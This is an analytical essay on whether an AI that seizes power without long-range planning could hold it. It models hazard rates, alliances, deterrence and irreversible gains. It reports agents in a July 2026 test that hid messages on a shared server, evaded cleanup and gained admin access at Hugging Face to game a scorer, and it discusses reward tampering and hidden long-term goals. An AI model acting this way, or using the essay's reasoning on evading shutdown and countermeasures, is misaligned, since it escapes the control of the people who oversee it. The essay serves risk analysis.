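# Whether Seized Power Can Be Held Without Long-Range Planning

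## What it means to seize power and to hold it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of resources and institutions that people now run, and people cannot get that control back. Writers who worry about this have mostly pictured an AI that plans for it. The AI has a goal that reaches far into the future, works out that power would serve that goal, behaves well while it is weak, and acts once it expects to win. But an AI could also seize power because an opening appeared, without a long-range plan. This would be an opportunistic takeover, and people disagree about whether it could last. Critics say that holding power is harder than seizing it, because the holder must resist years of attempts to take it back. Others reply that some gains are irreversible, or that the holder can deal with each threat as it arises.

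A small real case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on their tasks found a way to leave one another messages on a shared server, reached the internet through that server, and looked for ways to cheat. Over a weekend they gained administrator-level access to machines at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, agents had the same kind of access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. No human had told them to go after either target. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator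 METR, counted roughly 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The agents did not keep what they took. Many of their runs ended on July 12. By July 16, Hugging Face had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, and the company began stopping the test runs that day.

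Suppose instead that the agents had landed in the computers that run a national payment system, with an equally narrow aim. For them to control those computers a week later, engineers would have to fail to cut them off, or not dare to. To keep control for ten years, the agents would also have to outlast police investigations, replacements of hardware and software, at least one change of government, and newer AI systems built partly to dislodge them. After a century, every original machine would be scrap, so something would have to have kept making new ones.

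### Seizure, retention and the hazard rate

Seizure means gaining control of resources, territory or institutions against the will of those who held them. Retention means keeping that control, which can only be judged over a stated period. Three periods matter here: long enough to outlast the opponents' first response, a decade, and indefinitely. The first response is their immediate attempt to undo the seizure, which in July meant rebuilding machines and disabling passwords.

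METR already separates starting from holding when it assesses AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents inside the largest AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. In a June progress report, METR (2026) explained that a highly robust deployment would have been able to survive a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down, which is in effect a first response.

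The chance of holding power for a long time depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that someone who holds power at the start of a given period loses it during that period. If the hazard rate is *h* every year, the chance of still holding power after *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. Small differences in *h* have little effect in the first year but a large one over a century. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of still holding power is 99% after one year and about 37% after 100 years. At 2%, it is 98% after one year and about 13% after 100.

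| Yearly hazard rate | Still in control after 10 years | Still in control after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | practically never |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% |

Holding power indefinitely is a stricter standard still. With any constant hazard rate above zero, the chance of still holding power falls towards zero over time. Even a falling hazard rate may not be enough. If a holder has a 1-in-2 chance of losing power in the first year, 1-in-3 in the second, 1-in-4 in the third, and so on, the chance of lasting 99 years is 1 in 100, and it keeps falling. If the hazard rate instead starts at 5% and halves every year, the holder has about a 90% chance of never losing power. In general, a holder has some chance of keeping power forever only if the yearly hazard rates add up to a finite sum. So to claim that a seizure would be permanent is to claim that the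 danger to the holder falls towards zero quickly, which is roughly what people mean by lock-in.

Whoever seizes power and loses it may simply seize it again. To an outsider, repeated seizures can look a lot like holding power, but they require only a supply of openings. The July message board, for example, was not the agents' first. OpenAI had cleared an earlier one by rebuilding the server, before the managers in charge understood what the board was. OpenAI had also revoked the old credentials, but the agents found another way in and had a new board running on the rebuilt server by July 8.

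Whether humans lose power for good is a separate question from whether any single AI keeps it for long. If control passes from one AI system to another, the hazard rate for the original seizer would be high, but humans would still have little chance of recovering power. Arguments about AI takeover usually concern humans' loss of power, while arguments about how hard it is to hold power usually concern the individual holder, and the two are easy to confuse.

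### What "foresight" can mean

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it chooses what to do. Strategic foresight is more demanding, because it means predicting how opponents will act over a long period and choosing present actions accordingly. The everyday word "foresight" is less precise than either term and covers some things that can occur separately.

Predicting distant events is one of them. An actuary can estimate flood losses for 2080 without caring what happens then.

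Caring about distant outcomes is different from being able to forecast them. Economists represent this caring with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent values the next period compared with this one. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, an outcome ten years away counts for about 35% of the same outcome today, and an outcome a century away for less than 0.003%. An agent with that discount factor could forecast the whole century correctly and do nothing about it. Many people also care deeply about their grandchildren's prospects without knowing what will affect them.

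Long-range planning also requires sticking to a plan once it is made. A smoker may predict the illness, dread it, resolve to quit, and still keep smoking. The July agents had the opposite problem. They were extremely persistent, but on the basis of a bad prediction. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check *how* they had got it. So they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get around a check that, OpenAI reports, its version of the scorer never made.

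*AI Deception* (2025) divides the abilities involved in planning in a similar way. It separates long-term planning from strategic reasoning, which accounts for others' predicted responses, and from goal-directedness, which keeps an agent on its chosen plan. It does not list caring about distant outcomes separately. That is reasonable for a list of capabilities, but the omission matters here because an AI could excel at everything on the list and still fail to keep power if it cared about nothing beyond the end of the week.

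How much a seizer cares about the future also affects how it uses its power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats a very powerful AI as an autocrat. A ruler with a long time horizon has a reason to keep its subjects productive, since it will benefit later, whereas a short-term ruler has more reason to take what they have now. Several writers have suggested giving AIs short-term preferences to make them less inclined to seek power, but the paper warns that this could therefore backfire. The claim is about how harmful the AI's rule would be, not how long it would last, though subjects with less to lose would probably resist harder.

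Foresight in any of these senses is different from competence at the task in hand. Breaking into Hugging Face took skill, including the use of previously unknown flaws, but the aim went no further than a test score. Behaviour that has benefits much later also need not come from looking ahead. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that carries out complex strategies over long stretches of the video game StarCraft. He leaves open whether it represents the long-term consequences of its moves at all. He also mentions squirrels burying nuts for the winter as a similar caution against reading high-level planning into behaviour.

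### The long view in Carlsmith's account

Carlsmith's 2021 report is one of the fullest statements of the usual worry, and it includes keeping power from the start. The systems it describes as dangerous have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and have "strategic awareness". Strategic awareness means that the models of the world they plan with represent, reasonably accurately, what would follow from gaining *and maintaining* power over humans and the environment. Carlsmith offers two test questions that such a system could answer about as well as a human can: what would happen if it had more computing power, which is about gaining power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, which is about keeping it.

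The same pairing appears in an example about an electrical grid. An AI with faulty objectives runs the grid, and in certain storms it sends electricity to town A and none to town B, which could do serious harm. But the AI does not hack into extra computers to serve town A better, and it does not resist when humans take the grid away from it. Carlsmith regards a system like this as much less dangerous, because people can notice, contain and correct a system that will not defend its power.

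Strategic awareness requires foresight only in the sense of prediction. By design, the 2021 definitions do not require a system's objectives to be long-term. The other senses of foresight appear in a later essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, where Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions that must be in place before an AI "goes rogue", that is, seeks to gain and maintain power in ways nobody intended.

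The agency requirements are that the AI can search over plans, that planning really drives its behaviour, and that the search includes plans for going rogue. They also include "adequate execution coherence", which is another term for staying with a plan. The AI's later behaviour must be coherent enough that it carries out the plan it chose earlier instead of dropping it for some other priority.

Under the conditions on motivation, the AI must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and it must care about them far enough ahead for its power-seeking to succeed and for it to then use the power for whatever it wanted. An AI that must finish a coding task in ten minutes gains nothing from extra computers that it would need an hour to steal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, describes a model that cares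 about acquiring gold coins over the next six months but cannot escape human control for at least a year. The model has no reason to scheme for that escape, because it is "not patient enough". The horizon it needs depends on the speed of events, though, and if AI progress is fast, escape might become possible within the six months it cares about.

This condition requires only that the AI's concern extend over the time it takes to get power and use it, which for some goals could be as little as a month. The AI doesn't need to care about holding power for a decade, let alone forever.

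The remaining conditions concern incentives, and require that going rogue look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system to steal $10 million. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of success, which means stealing the money *and getting away with it*. If the police catch her the following year, she has failed. Her estimate therefore already includes the chance of keeping the money, and she can't make it without considering what happens after the theft.

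Suppose a thief's hack has an 80% chance of working, and a 50% chance of working without her ever being caught. Her true chance of success is 50%, but if she thinks only as far as the bank transfer, she will put it at 80%. This makes the theft look better than it is, so she might attempt it when a thief who looked further ahead would not.

Carlsmith expects real AI systems to meet most of the agency and motivation conditions by default, since companies want AIs that can plan and finish long projects, but is less sure about the time horizon. Helping a company grow over five years takes some patience, but many useful tasks take very little. This uncertainty is a weakness in the usual account, which relies heavily on long-range goals. For example, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) summarises the literature on AIs that hide their true objectives until humans can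 no longer interfere, and describes those objectives as "long-term" or "broadly-scoped".

### If nobody planned the takeover

Seizing power requires less of an AI if it can be done without a long-range plan. The AI still has to be capable, and it has to want something that controlling the computers would help with in the next hour or the next few days, but it need not have imagined being in charge. A short time horizon is therefore less reassuring than it seemed. The threat of punishment next year deters only an agent that thinks about next year, and investigators looking for a long-running hidden scheme may find nothing because the AI never had one.

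The plan also explained how the AI would stay in power, though hardly anyone remarked on it. An AI that had thought through a takeover would have considered the counterattack, and would have waited if it expected to lose. An opportunistic AI has not made that assessment. It may hold a payment system with no idea what the central bank will do a few days later, and perhaps no interest in still holding it by then. If so, it resembles the AI in charge of the grid, which does harm for a while and is then switched off. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the July case, seems to think the agents' aims could change. Platformer quotes Cotra listing the "ambition and horizon length of misaligned goals" among the dimensions along which there could be another jump.

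Whether an opportunistic takeover could last depends on whether holding power requires foresight. If it does, it also depends on whether the seizer must have that foresight when it takes power or could acquire it afterwards, in whatever time the first response leaves.

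## The case that holding power requires foresight

The critics start from the fact that a seizure reverses the roles of attacker and defender. The agents in July needed to find only one flaw in Hugging Face's systems, all of which Hugging Face had to protect. An AI that has just taken over a payment system must likewise guard many machines and accounts against human opponents who need only one way in.

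The version of the argument below is a reconstruction. The authors who supply its parts were mostly writing about something else.

1. To seize power, an AI needs one opening. It acts at one moment, against one weak point.
2. To hold power, it has to guard everything its control depends on, all the time, while its opponents choose when and where to attack.
3. The opponents learn from their failures, and they can join forces.
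4. Sooner or later they will find an attack that works before the AI can respond, unless the AI has prepared for it.
5. To prepare, the AI has to predict what its opponents will do and give something up now in order to be safer later. That is strategic foresight.
6. So an AI without strategic foresight may seize power, but it will not keep it for long.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that guarding is harder than attacking. Suppose opponents make 20 serious attempts a year to dislodge the AI, and it defeats 99 out of every 100. It then has about an 18% chance of losing power each year, and a 13% chance of lasting a decade. To bring the yearly risk down to 1%, it would have to defeat all but one attempt in 2,000. Someone trying to seize power with the same 1% odds per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The calculation leaves out some things that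 help the holder. It can also learn from failed attacks, and its opponents may run out of people or money.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that some attacks will succeed too quickly for an unprepared AI to respond. Anyone who thinks fast reactions are enough will reject that claim. Critics of that view respond that a holder of power has to deal with human countermeasures, avoid shutdown, build a coalition, and defend itself against retaliation.

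### Countermeasures and shutdown

Suppose engineers have given up on recovering the payment system's computers. They could instead build a second payment system on new machines in another city and move every bank onto it over a weekend. The AI could defend its own machines perfectly and still lose control of payments, because nobody would be using those machines. To prevent this, it would have to anticipate the move months earlier and watch things with no obvious connection to payments, such as orders for servers.

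An AI without enough computing to watch everyone has to choose whom to watch, so it has to predict who will matter. If its computers could read 10 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) in six months, it could read only about five tokens, or roughly four words, a minute for each of 8 billion people. With a hundred times as much computing, it might be able to watch everyone and not have to guess where the danger was.

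An AI that seized power may also have less to guard against than the critics suppose. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales points out that an AI might be able to neutralise humanity as a threat just by restricting access to a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. It would still have to decide which technologies to restrict, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

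Shutdown is especially hard for the AI to guard against because the danger grows while nothing seems to be happening. In the first week, people may not dare to switch off the payment system, since nobody would get paid. But they will work to reduce the damage by printing cash and setting up backup accounts, and after six months a shutdown might mean only a weekend of disruption. An AI that looked only at the present would see that nobody had attacked it and conclude that it was safe. To hold power, the AI would also have to know what its own operation depends on, from electricity to the people who repair the machines.

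Some policy proposals would shorten the period in which people don't dare to act. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list several ways of keeping AI systems under control, including circuit breakers that stop a system automatically and backups for critical components. They also want governments to invest in "resilience", meaning society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Their main concern is to stop AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power at all, and they don't argue that seizing power is easier than holding it. They concede that some measures they favour, such as releasing AI models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

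In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter based on the essay, that restricting who can have dangerous AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. They were writing about human misuse of AI, but their argument has some bearing on holding power. If many organisations can do the same job, an AI that takes over one of them hasn't gained much, and it has to work out which of the others people will turn to next.

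Bales comes closest to describing all four tasks together. He assumes that AI systems will seek and gain power, and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. If an AI used force, he argues, humans would plausibly retaliate, perhaps by trying to shut it down. They would use whatever AI systems they still controlled, and even less sophisticated ones could reduce the AI's advantage. If several AI systems were competing for power, humans might ally with some against others. Bales concludes that an AI might do better to trade with people than to use force. This is a reason for an AI not to attempt a seizure, but he doesn't claim that a successful one would later collapse.

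### Keeping allies

An AI that controls one institution will usually need help from people or AI systems it doesn't control. It will also want to stop its opponents from uniting, which they have good reason to do because a takeover would be bad for almost everyone. To divide them, the AI has to offer deals that they believe it will keep.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, gives an exact condition for this. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, betrayal always pays better. But suppose the AI's ally cooperates until the AI betrays it and then never cooperates again. Let *d* be the AI's discount factor from one round to the next. If the AI always cooperates, its total payoff is

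3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

If it betrays now, it gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so the condition is

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

An AI with a discount factor of 0.6 values cooperation at 7.5 and betrayal at 6.5, so it stays loyal. At 0.4, it values cooperation at 5 and betrayal at about 5.7, so it betrays its ally. The ally can't deter this within the game, because permanent punishment is already the harshest response. If the ally can make the same calculation, it may refuse to form the alliance at all.

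The 0.5 threshold is specific to these payoffs. If the payoff for betrayal were 10 instead of 5, the AI would need a discount factor of at least 0.78. It would also need more patience if it were good at hiding betrayals, so the skill at deception that may help an AI seize power makes alliances harder to sustain afterwards. If the ally takes *k* rounds to notice a betrayal, the condition becomes *d*^*k* ≥ 0.5. With monthly rounds and a betrayal that stays hidden for a year, the AI needs a monthly discount factor of about 0.94.

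An insecure hold on power has a similar effect. If the AI might lose power before the next round, and would get nothing from then on, its effective discount factor is its original discount factor multiplied by its chance of staying in power. With a discount factor of 0.6 and a 20% chance of losing power each round, this comes to 0.48, just below the threshold. An AI that would be loyal to its allies if its position were secure may therefore betray them because it might lose power. Its allies' loyalty weakens in the same way if they doubt that it will survive.

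Still, the threshold is easier to meet when the players meet often. An AI that values a benefit next year at a tenth of the same benefit now has a discount factor of 0.1 between meetings if it deals with its allies once a year, but 0.994 if it deals with them every day. Only an extremely short-sighted AI would fail to keep allies whom it met daily and who noticed betrayals at once.

An AI that stops caring at a fixed date has a different problem because its alliances will break down early. If the date is Friday, the AI will betray its ally that day, and an ally who knows this will do the same. Neither then gains anything by cooperating on Thursday, so they will betray each other then instead. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so they will betray each other today.

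These results all concern how much the AI cares about the future, not how well it predicts the future. The ally's strategy requires only remembering whether anyone has cheated, so an AI could maintain an alliance without forecasting if it had somehow acquired a habit of cooperating with anyone who had not betrayed it.

### Threats that are costly to carry out

The AI could also try to deter attacks by threatening retaliation, such as cutting off a city's electricity if anyone raids its data centre. Carrying out the threat after a raid would not undo the raid, and the AI might lose equipment or turn more people against itself. The benefit comes later, when other opponents believe its next threat.

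Suppose the AI loses 4 now by retaliating, and its reputation for retaliating then prevents a loss of 1 in every later round. Preventing those losses is worth *d*/(1 − *d*) now, which is at least 4 only if *d* is at least 0.8. If the AI loses 2 by retaliating and prevents a loss of 2 in each later round, the threshold is 0.5 again. Below the threshold, the AI has no reason to retaliate, and opponents who know this can ignore its threat.

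The AI can avoid this problem if it loses nothing by retaliating. It could also build a device that retaliates automatically, but it would have to do so before any attack, to guard against attacks that might never come, and that also requires some concern for the future. Deterrence also requires the AI to predict what its opponents will tolerate. People might accept a month without electricity if they thought the alternative was losing control for good.

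Bales notes that AI systems much more capable than people might have little to fear from them, while much weaker ones would not gain power over people in the first place. The case for foresight therefore applies mainly to AIs in between, and Bales leaves open whether such a range exists. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* suggests that the usual accounts of AI risk depend heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces much more complicated trade-offs, which would include the effort of defending what it takes.

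### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

An AI that cared about the distant future might still not plan for it much better than people do. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), argue that it wouldn't. They ask whether humans would lose control to an AI, and do not discuss whether it could then keep power, but their argument bears on that question too.

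Barak and Edelman argue that because humans will have AI tools of their own, a contest between humans and AI would set AI systems with long-term goals against humans aided by "short-term AI". By this they mean systems that produce work people can judge on its merits, like a piece of software or a design for a bridge. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They say the loss of human control that worries them would occur only if AIs with long-term goals were so much more useful in some important fields that anyone who did without them would fall far behind.

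Barak and Edelman doubt this because they think long-range strategy offers diminishing returns to intelligence. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one a few days ahead. But because weather is chaotic, small unknowns grow until they swamp any forecast, and far enough ahead the best model does no better than the seasonal average. They think politics and business are similar, and that a much more intelligent AI would therefore be a far better engineer than any human but only a slightly better chief executive, if that.

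As evidence, they cite the scores of Swedish men on tests taken for military service. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, chief executives of large companies about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that more intelligence would not help. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented on the essay and called this its least convincing part. He pointed out that chief executives are still unusually clever, that they also need experience and other abilities, and that companies don't always choose the best candidate.

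In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because so much of the remaining error comes from chance.

Barak and Edelman also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a long sequence, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the system rarely gets a reward. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, it would complete 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. They wrote before AI companies made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks, so this point is weaker today than the one about chaos.

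Applied to holding power, their argument would go roughly as follows. An AI's skill at hacking might get it into the payment system. But the people trying to remove it would also have AI hackers, and over the following years neither side would be much better than the other at planning. Barak and Edelman say that short-term AI could help humans secure their systems, for instance by producing far more software with mathematical proofs that it behaves as intended. That would help prevent a seizure, and might also help people rebuild afterwards on machines the AI could not enter.

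### If nobody can see far ahead

Critics of the takeover story want to claim both that an AI needs long-range foresight to keep power and that the world is too chaotic for anyone to have much of it. These claims are in tension, because if planning years ahead hardly helps, an AI won't lose power for lack of it, and its opponents can't plan a ten-year campaign either. The struggle would then be a long series of short contests over particular machines and institutions, and by Barak and Edelman's own account, AI does best at short-term tasks. Humans would share that advantage only while they had comparably good AI systems on their side.

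Frequent surprises still favour the opponents in one way, because they can fail many times and try again, while the holder may lose power after a single failure. The exception is an AI that can easily seize power again after losing it.

The holder can also prepare for surprises without predicting them. A household that stores food and water doesn't need to know whether a flood or a strike is coming. Similarly, an AI could keep spare computers in several countries and build up reserves of money, which would help in almost any crisis. Another commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, keep growing instead of returning to an average, which leaves plenty of room for long-range plans to accumulate them. Barak replied that fairly simple rules best capture the predictable part of the future, which would limit how much cleverer planners could gain.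 But if he is right, simple rules could also be enough for a holder of power.

It would still have to be willing to follow them. Spare computers cost money today and may never be needed, so an AI that cares only about this week won't buy them, even if it can easily see that they would be useful. If the world is as chaotic as Barak and Edelman think, the critics should drop the claim that a holder must predict its opponents' moves years ahead and defend the narrower claim that it must care what happens to it years from now. The prisoner's dilemma also supports this narrower claim.

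Their essay is less reassuring about the seizure itself. Barak and Edelman write that short-term systems cannot have long-term goals such as taking over the world, but an opportunistic takeover doesn't require such a goal. Another commenter argued that if AI has no advantage in long, intricate plans, it will use short, simple ones that suit its strengths, such as breaking into as many computers as it can. The July agents did something like this on a small scale for a test score.

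### Christiano's replies

Christiano agreed with much of the essay. He thought short, well-defined decisions would probably be AI's comparative advantage, and he shared the doubts about an AI outwitting humanity with an elaborate plan. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10–20%. His main objection was that Barak and Edelman had considered only one reason for powerful AIs to have long-term goals, namely that people want help with long-range planning. He described two ways AIs could acquire such goals even if people wanted AI only for short tasks.

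One argument begins with cheating. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it according to how well the software seems to work in its first hour. Some AIs will learn to fake the results. The company notices later and trains them not to. This may teach them not to cheat, or it may only teach them to avoid cheating that people will *eventually* catch. An AI that has learned the latter has to care about what people will find out next month. Christiano also gave a version that works by selection. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and cheat whenever they can, while 5% have long-term goals and hold back, then removing the cheats leaves only systems with long-term goals. His "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering of this kind would become a significant problem.

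In the other, an AI happens to acquire a long-term goal during training. It then has a reason to perform well, because poor performance would lead the training process to change the goal. Many long-term goals would produce the same good behaviour, so training would not remove them. Christiano estimated about a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

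Edelman replied that companies would want to stop the tampering because it would hurt their businesses, and that the essay's conclusion would fail only if hidden long-term goals arose in nearly every system. Christiano accepted that things would be much better if such goals arose only sometimes. But people might still be unable to tell which systems had them, or the systems without them might cheat too much to be useful.

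If Christiano is right, the critics cannot count on AI systems staying short-sighted. Efforts to correct an AI's behaviour could unintentionally give it the patience it needs to keep allies. Christiano also warned that if people keep fixing every failure they can undo and train against, the ones left at the end will be those they can't, such as a permanent loss of human control. The AIs responsible would need only ordinary human ability at long-range planning, since they could rely mostly on their advantage in short-term tasks.

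Edelman also asked why tampering that caused no great trouble until humans had permanently lost control would start causing trouble afterwards, unless the AIs were cooperating or did not mind other AIs tampering with them. This bears on whether such AIs could hold power together, because an AI that fakes its results to deceive people may also fake them to deceive other AIs. A group of such AIs could find it easier to escape human correction than to run a payment system together for ten years.

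Christiano also thought that Barak and Edelman greatly underestimated how hard it would be to prevent or deter bad behaviour by AI. If AI systems are better than people at short tasks, people will need AI help to contain other AIs, and if alignment problems are widespread, the AIs assigned to defend people may join the other side. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, also disputes their view that controlling AI systems can be enough without aligning them. The risk that AIs will switch sides undermines the premise that the holder's opponents can join forces, because their coalition might lose its most useful members.

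Like any other allies, though, the deserters would have to trust one another. Bales mentions a binding contract as one way around this problem. AI systems with quite limited goals might agree to seize control together and use it to serve all of their goals. If the agreement were guaranteed to hold, none of them would need to be patient. As he says, this relies on strong assumptions about how well AI systems can coordinate.

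Finally, looking ahead might be easier to learn than the critics suppose. Christiano thinks that most planning consists of short-term reasoning applied to long-term questions. A language model is trained to predict the next word, but it still learns a good deal about how wars and businesses develop over years. So an AI that had seized a payment system without a plan might be able to produce a reasonable one that afternoon, though it would do so only if it still wanted to keep the system.

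## The reply that some gains cannot be reversed

The critics assume that the people who lost the payment system will keep trying for years to get it back. But if nobody can undo the seizure, the holder has no countermeasures to predict and no reason to give anything up now for the sake of safety later, so it no longer needs to plan ahead.

A gain could become irreversible in three main ways. The seizure might destroy the opponents' capacity to respond, a mechanism or commitment might defend the gain automatically, or defence might be so much easier than attack that whoever holds a gain keeps it. The foresight these require from the seizer ranges from hardly any to a good deal.

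### How quickly the danger has to fall

If a gain is truly irreversible, the hazard rate is zero. The reply can get by with less than that, as long as the hazard rate falls fast enough. A holder with a 50% chance of losing power in the first year, 25% in the second, 12.5% in the third, and so on looks much worse off than one with a constant hazard rate of 5%. But its chance of never losing power is

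(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/16) × … ≈ 0.29.

| Years since the seizure | Still in control, constant 5% hazard | Still in control, 50% hazard that halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 30% |
| 10 | 60% | 29% |
| 25 | 28% | 29% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 29% |

The holder with the falling hazard rate has the better odds from about year 25. It faces nearly all of its danger at the start, and if it is still in power after five years, it has a 97% chance of staying there forever. It has to be good at surviving the first response and the few hard years that follow, but after that it is likely to keep power even if it plans rather badly.

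The chance of keeping power depends heavily on how quickly the hazard rate falls, though. If the rate started at 50% but halved only every ten years, the chance of never losing power would be about 1 in 6,300. Anyone who claims that a seizure would make the seizer's power permanent therefore has to explain why the hazard rate would fall quickly enough.

### Destroying the opponents' capacity to respond

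In the most extreme case, no opponents survive. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give human extinction as an example of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define a feature of the long-run future as locked in when its outcome was really uncertain and some event then leaves far fewer outcomes with any serious chance. This doesn't require anyone to hold power. Another of their examples is a future in which independent groups spread through space in different directions until nobody could ever coordinate them again.

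Even human extinction might not permanently remove every rival. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. But that could take hundreds of millions of years, long enough to make the gain irreversible for any practical purpose.

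An AI that destroyed its opponents would need almost no strategic foresight. It might destroy them only because they were interfering with something it wanted at the time. It would have to keep running without human workers, which may be much harder than getting rid of them, but it would not have to anticipate its opponents' moves.

Partial destruction is less reliable because people rebuild. Suppose an attack on chip factories and power stations cut the yearly hazard rate to 1%, and the rate then doubled every five years as people recovered. It would be back at 16% after 20 years. To prevent this, the AI would have to notice the rebuilding and stop it, so it would still have to guard what it took.

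### Letting a mechanism do the defending

An AI too impatient to carry out its threats could still make credible ones if it had no way to back down. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let people or countries make irrevocable and credible commitments. Their example is a country committing to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating also hurts that country.

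A seizer that cares only about this week would not set up such a mechanism before an attack, but it could inherit one. An AI that took over a country's nuclear command system would also take over threats that other countries already believed.

Mechanisms also respond only to what their designers anticipated. A device that cut off a city's electricity whenever someone raided the payment system's data centre would do nothing about engineers who quietly built a second payment system somewhere else. To deal with that, the mechanism would have to interpret new situations, as a government does, rather than react to a fixed trigger.

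### When defence is easier than attack

MacAskill also considers indefinite "defense-dominance". The term comes from the study of international relations and describes conditions in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, so that even a fairly weak holder can keep what it has. If those conditions lasted, the distribution of resources that existed when they began could last too.

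He concedes that defensive advantages have never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders for a while, until attackers found ways around them. His main example of a possible exception is space. If star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, and settlement could start soon after an explosion in AI-driven technology. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. The argument depends heavily on star systems being easy to defend, and nobody knows how a war between them would go.

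*How to make the future better*, a related Forethought essay, describes how a country or company with a temporary technological lead could claim unowned resources in our solar system. The claimant might gain a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could then outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone.

If defending is much easier than attacking, an AI should have had great difficulty seizing anything. The argument from defence-dominance therefore works best for things that nobody was defending, such as asteroids, or that their owners had left unguarded. It would also work if the AI attacked while attacking was easy and defending became easier afterwards.

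The reply works badly for computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident that most threats from human opponents could be handled, but they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty. They worry that if power were very centralised, a single hack could cause trouble everywhere.

### How an institution could last for a million years

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed case that power could be made to last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build an institution that competently pursued almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about how likely anyone is to build such an institution.

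The institution must first preserve its goal. Written rules are a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. But an institution could store its goal in the form of an AI that it can consult. If the goal were to preserve democracy, the institution could start up an AI that had studied the founders' views in great detail, describe the new situation to it, and ask for a ruling.

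Digital error correction would keep that stored mind intact. In the simplest version, the institution keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the value that most of them share. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, a majority of five about once in 100,000, and a majority of eleven about once in 2 billion. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a meteor strike could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world. After that, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

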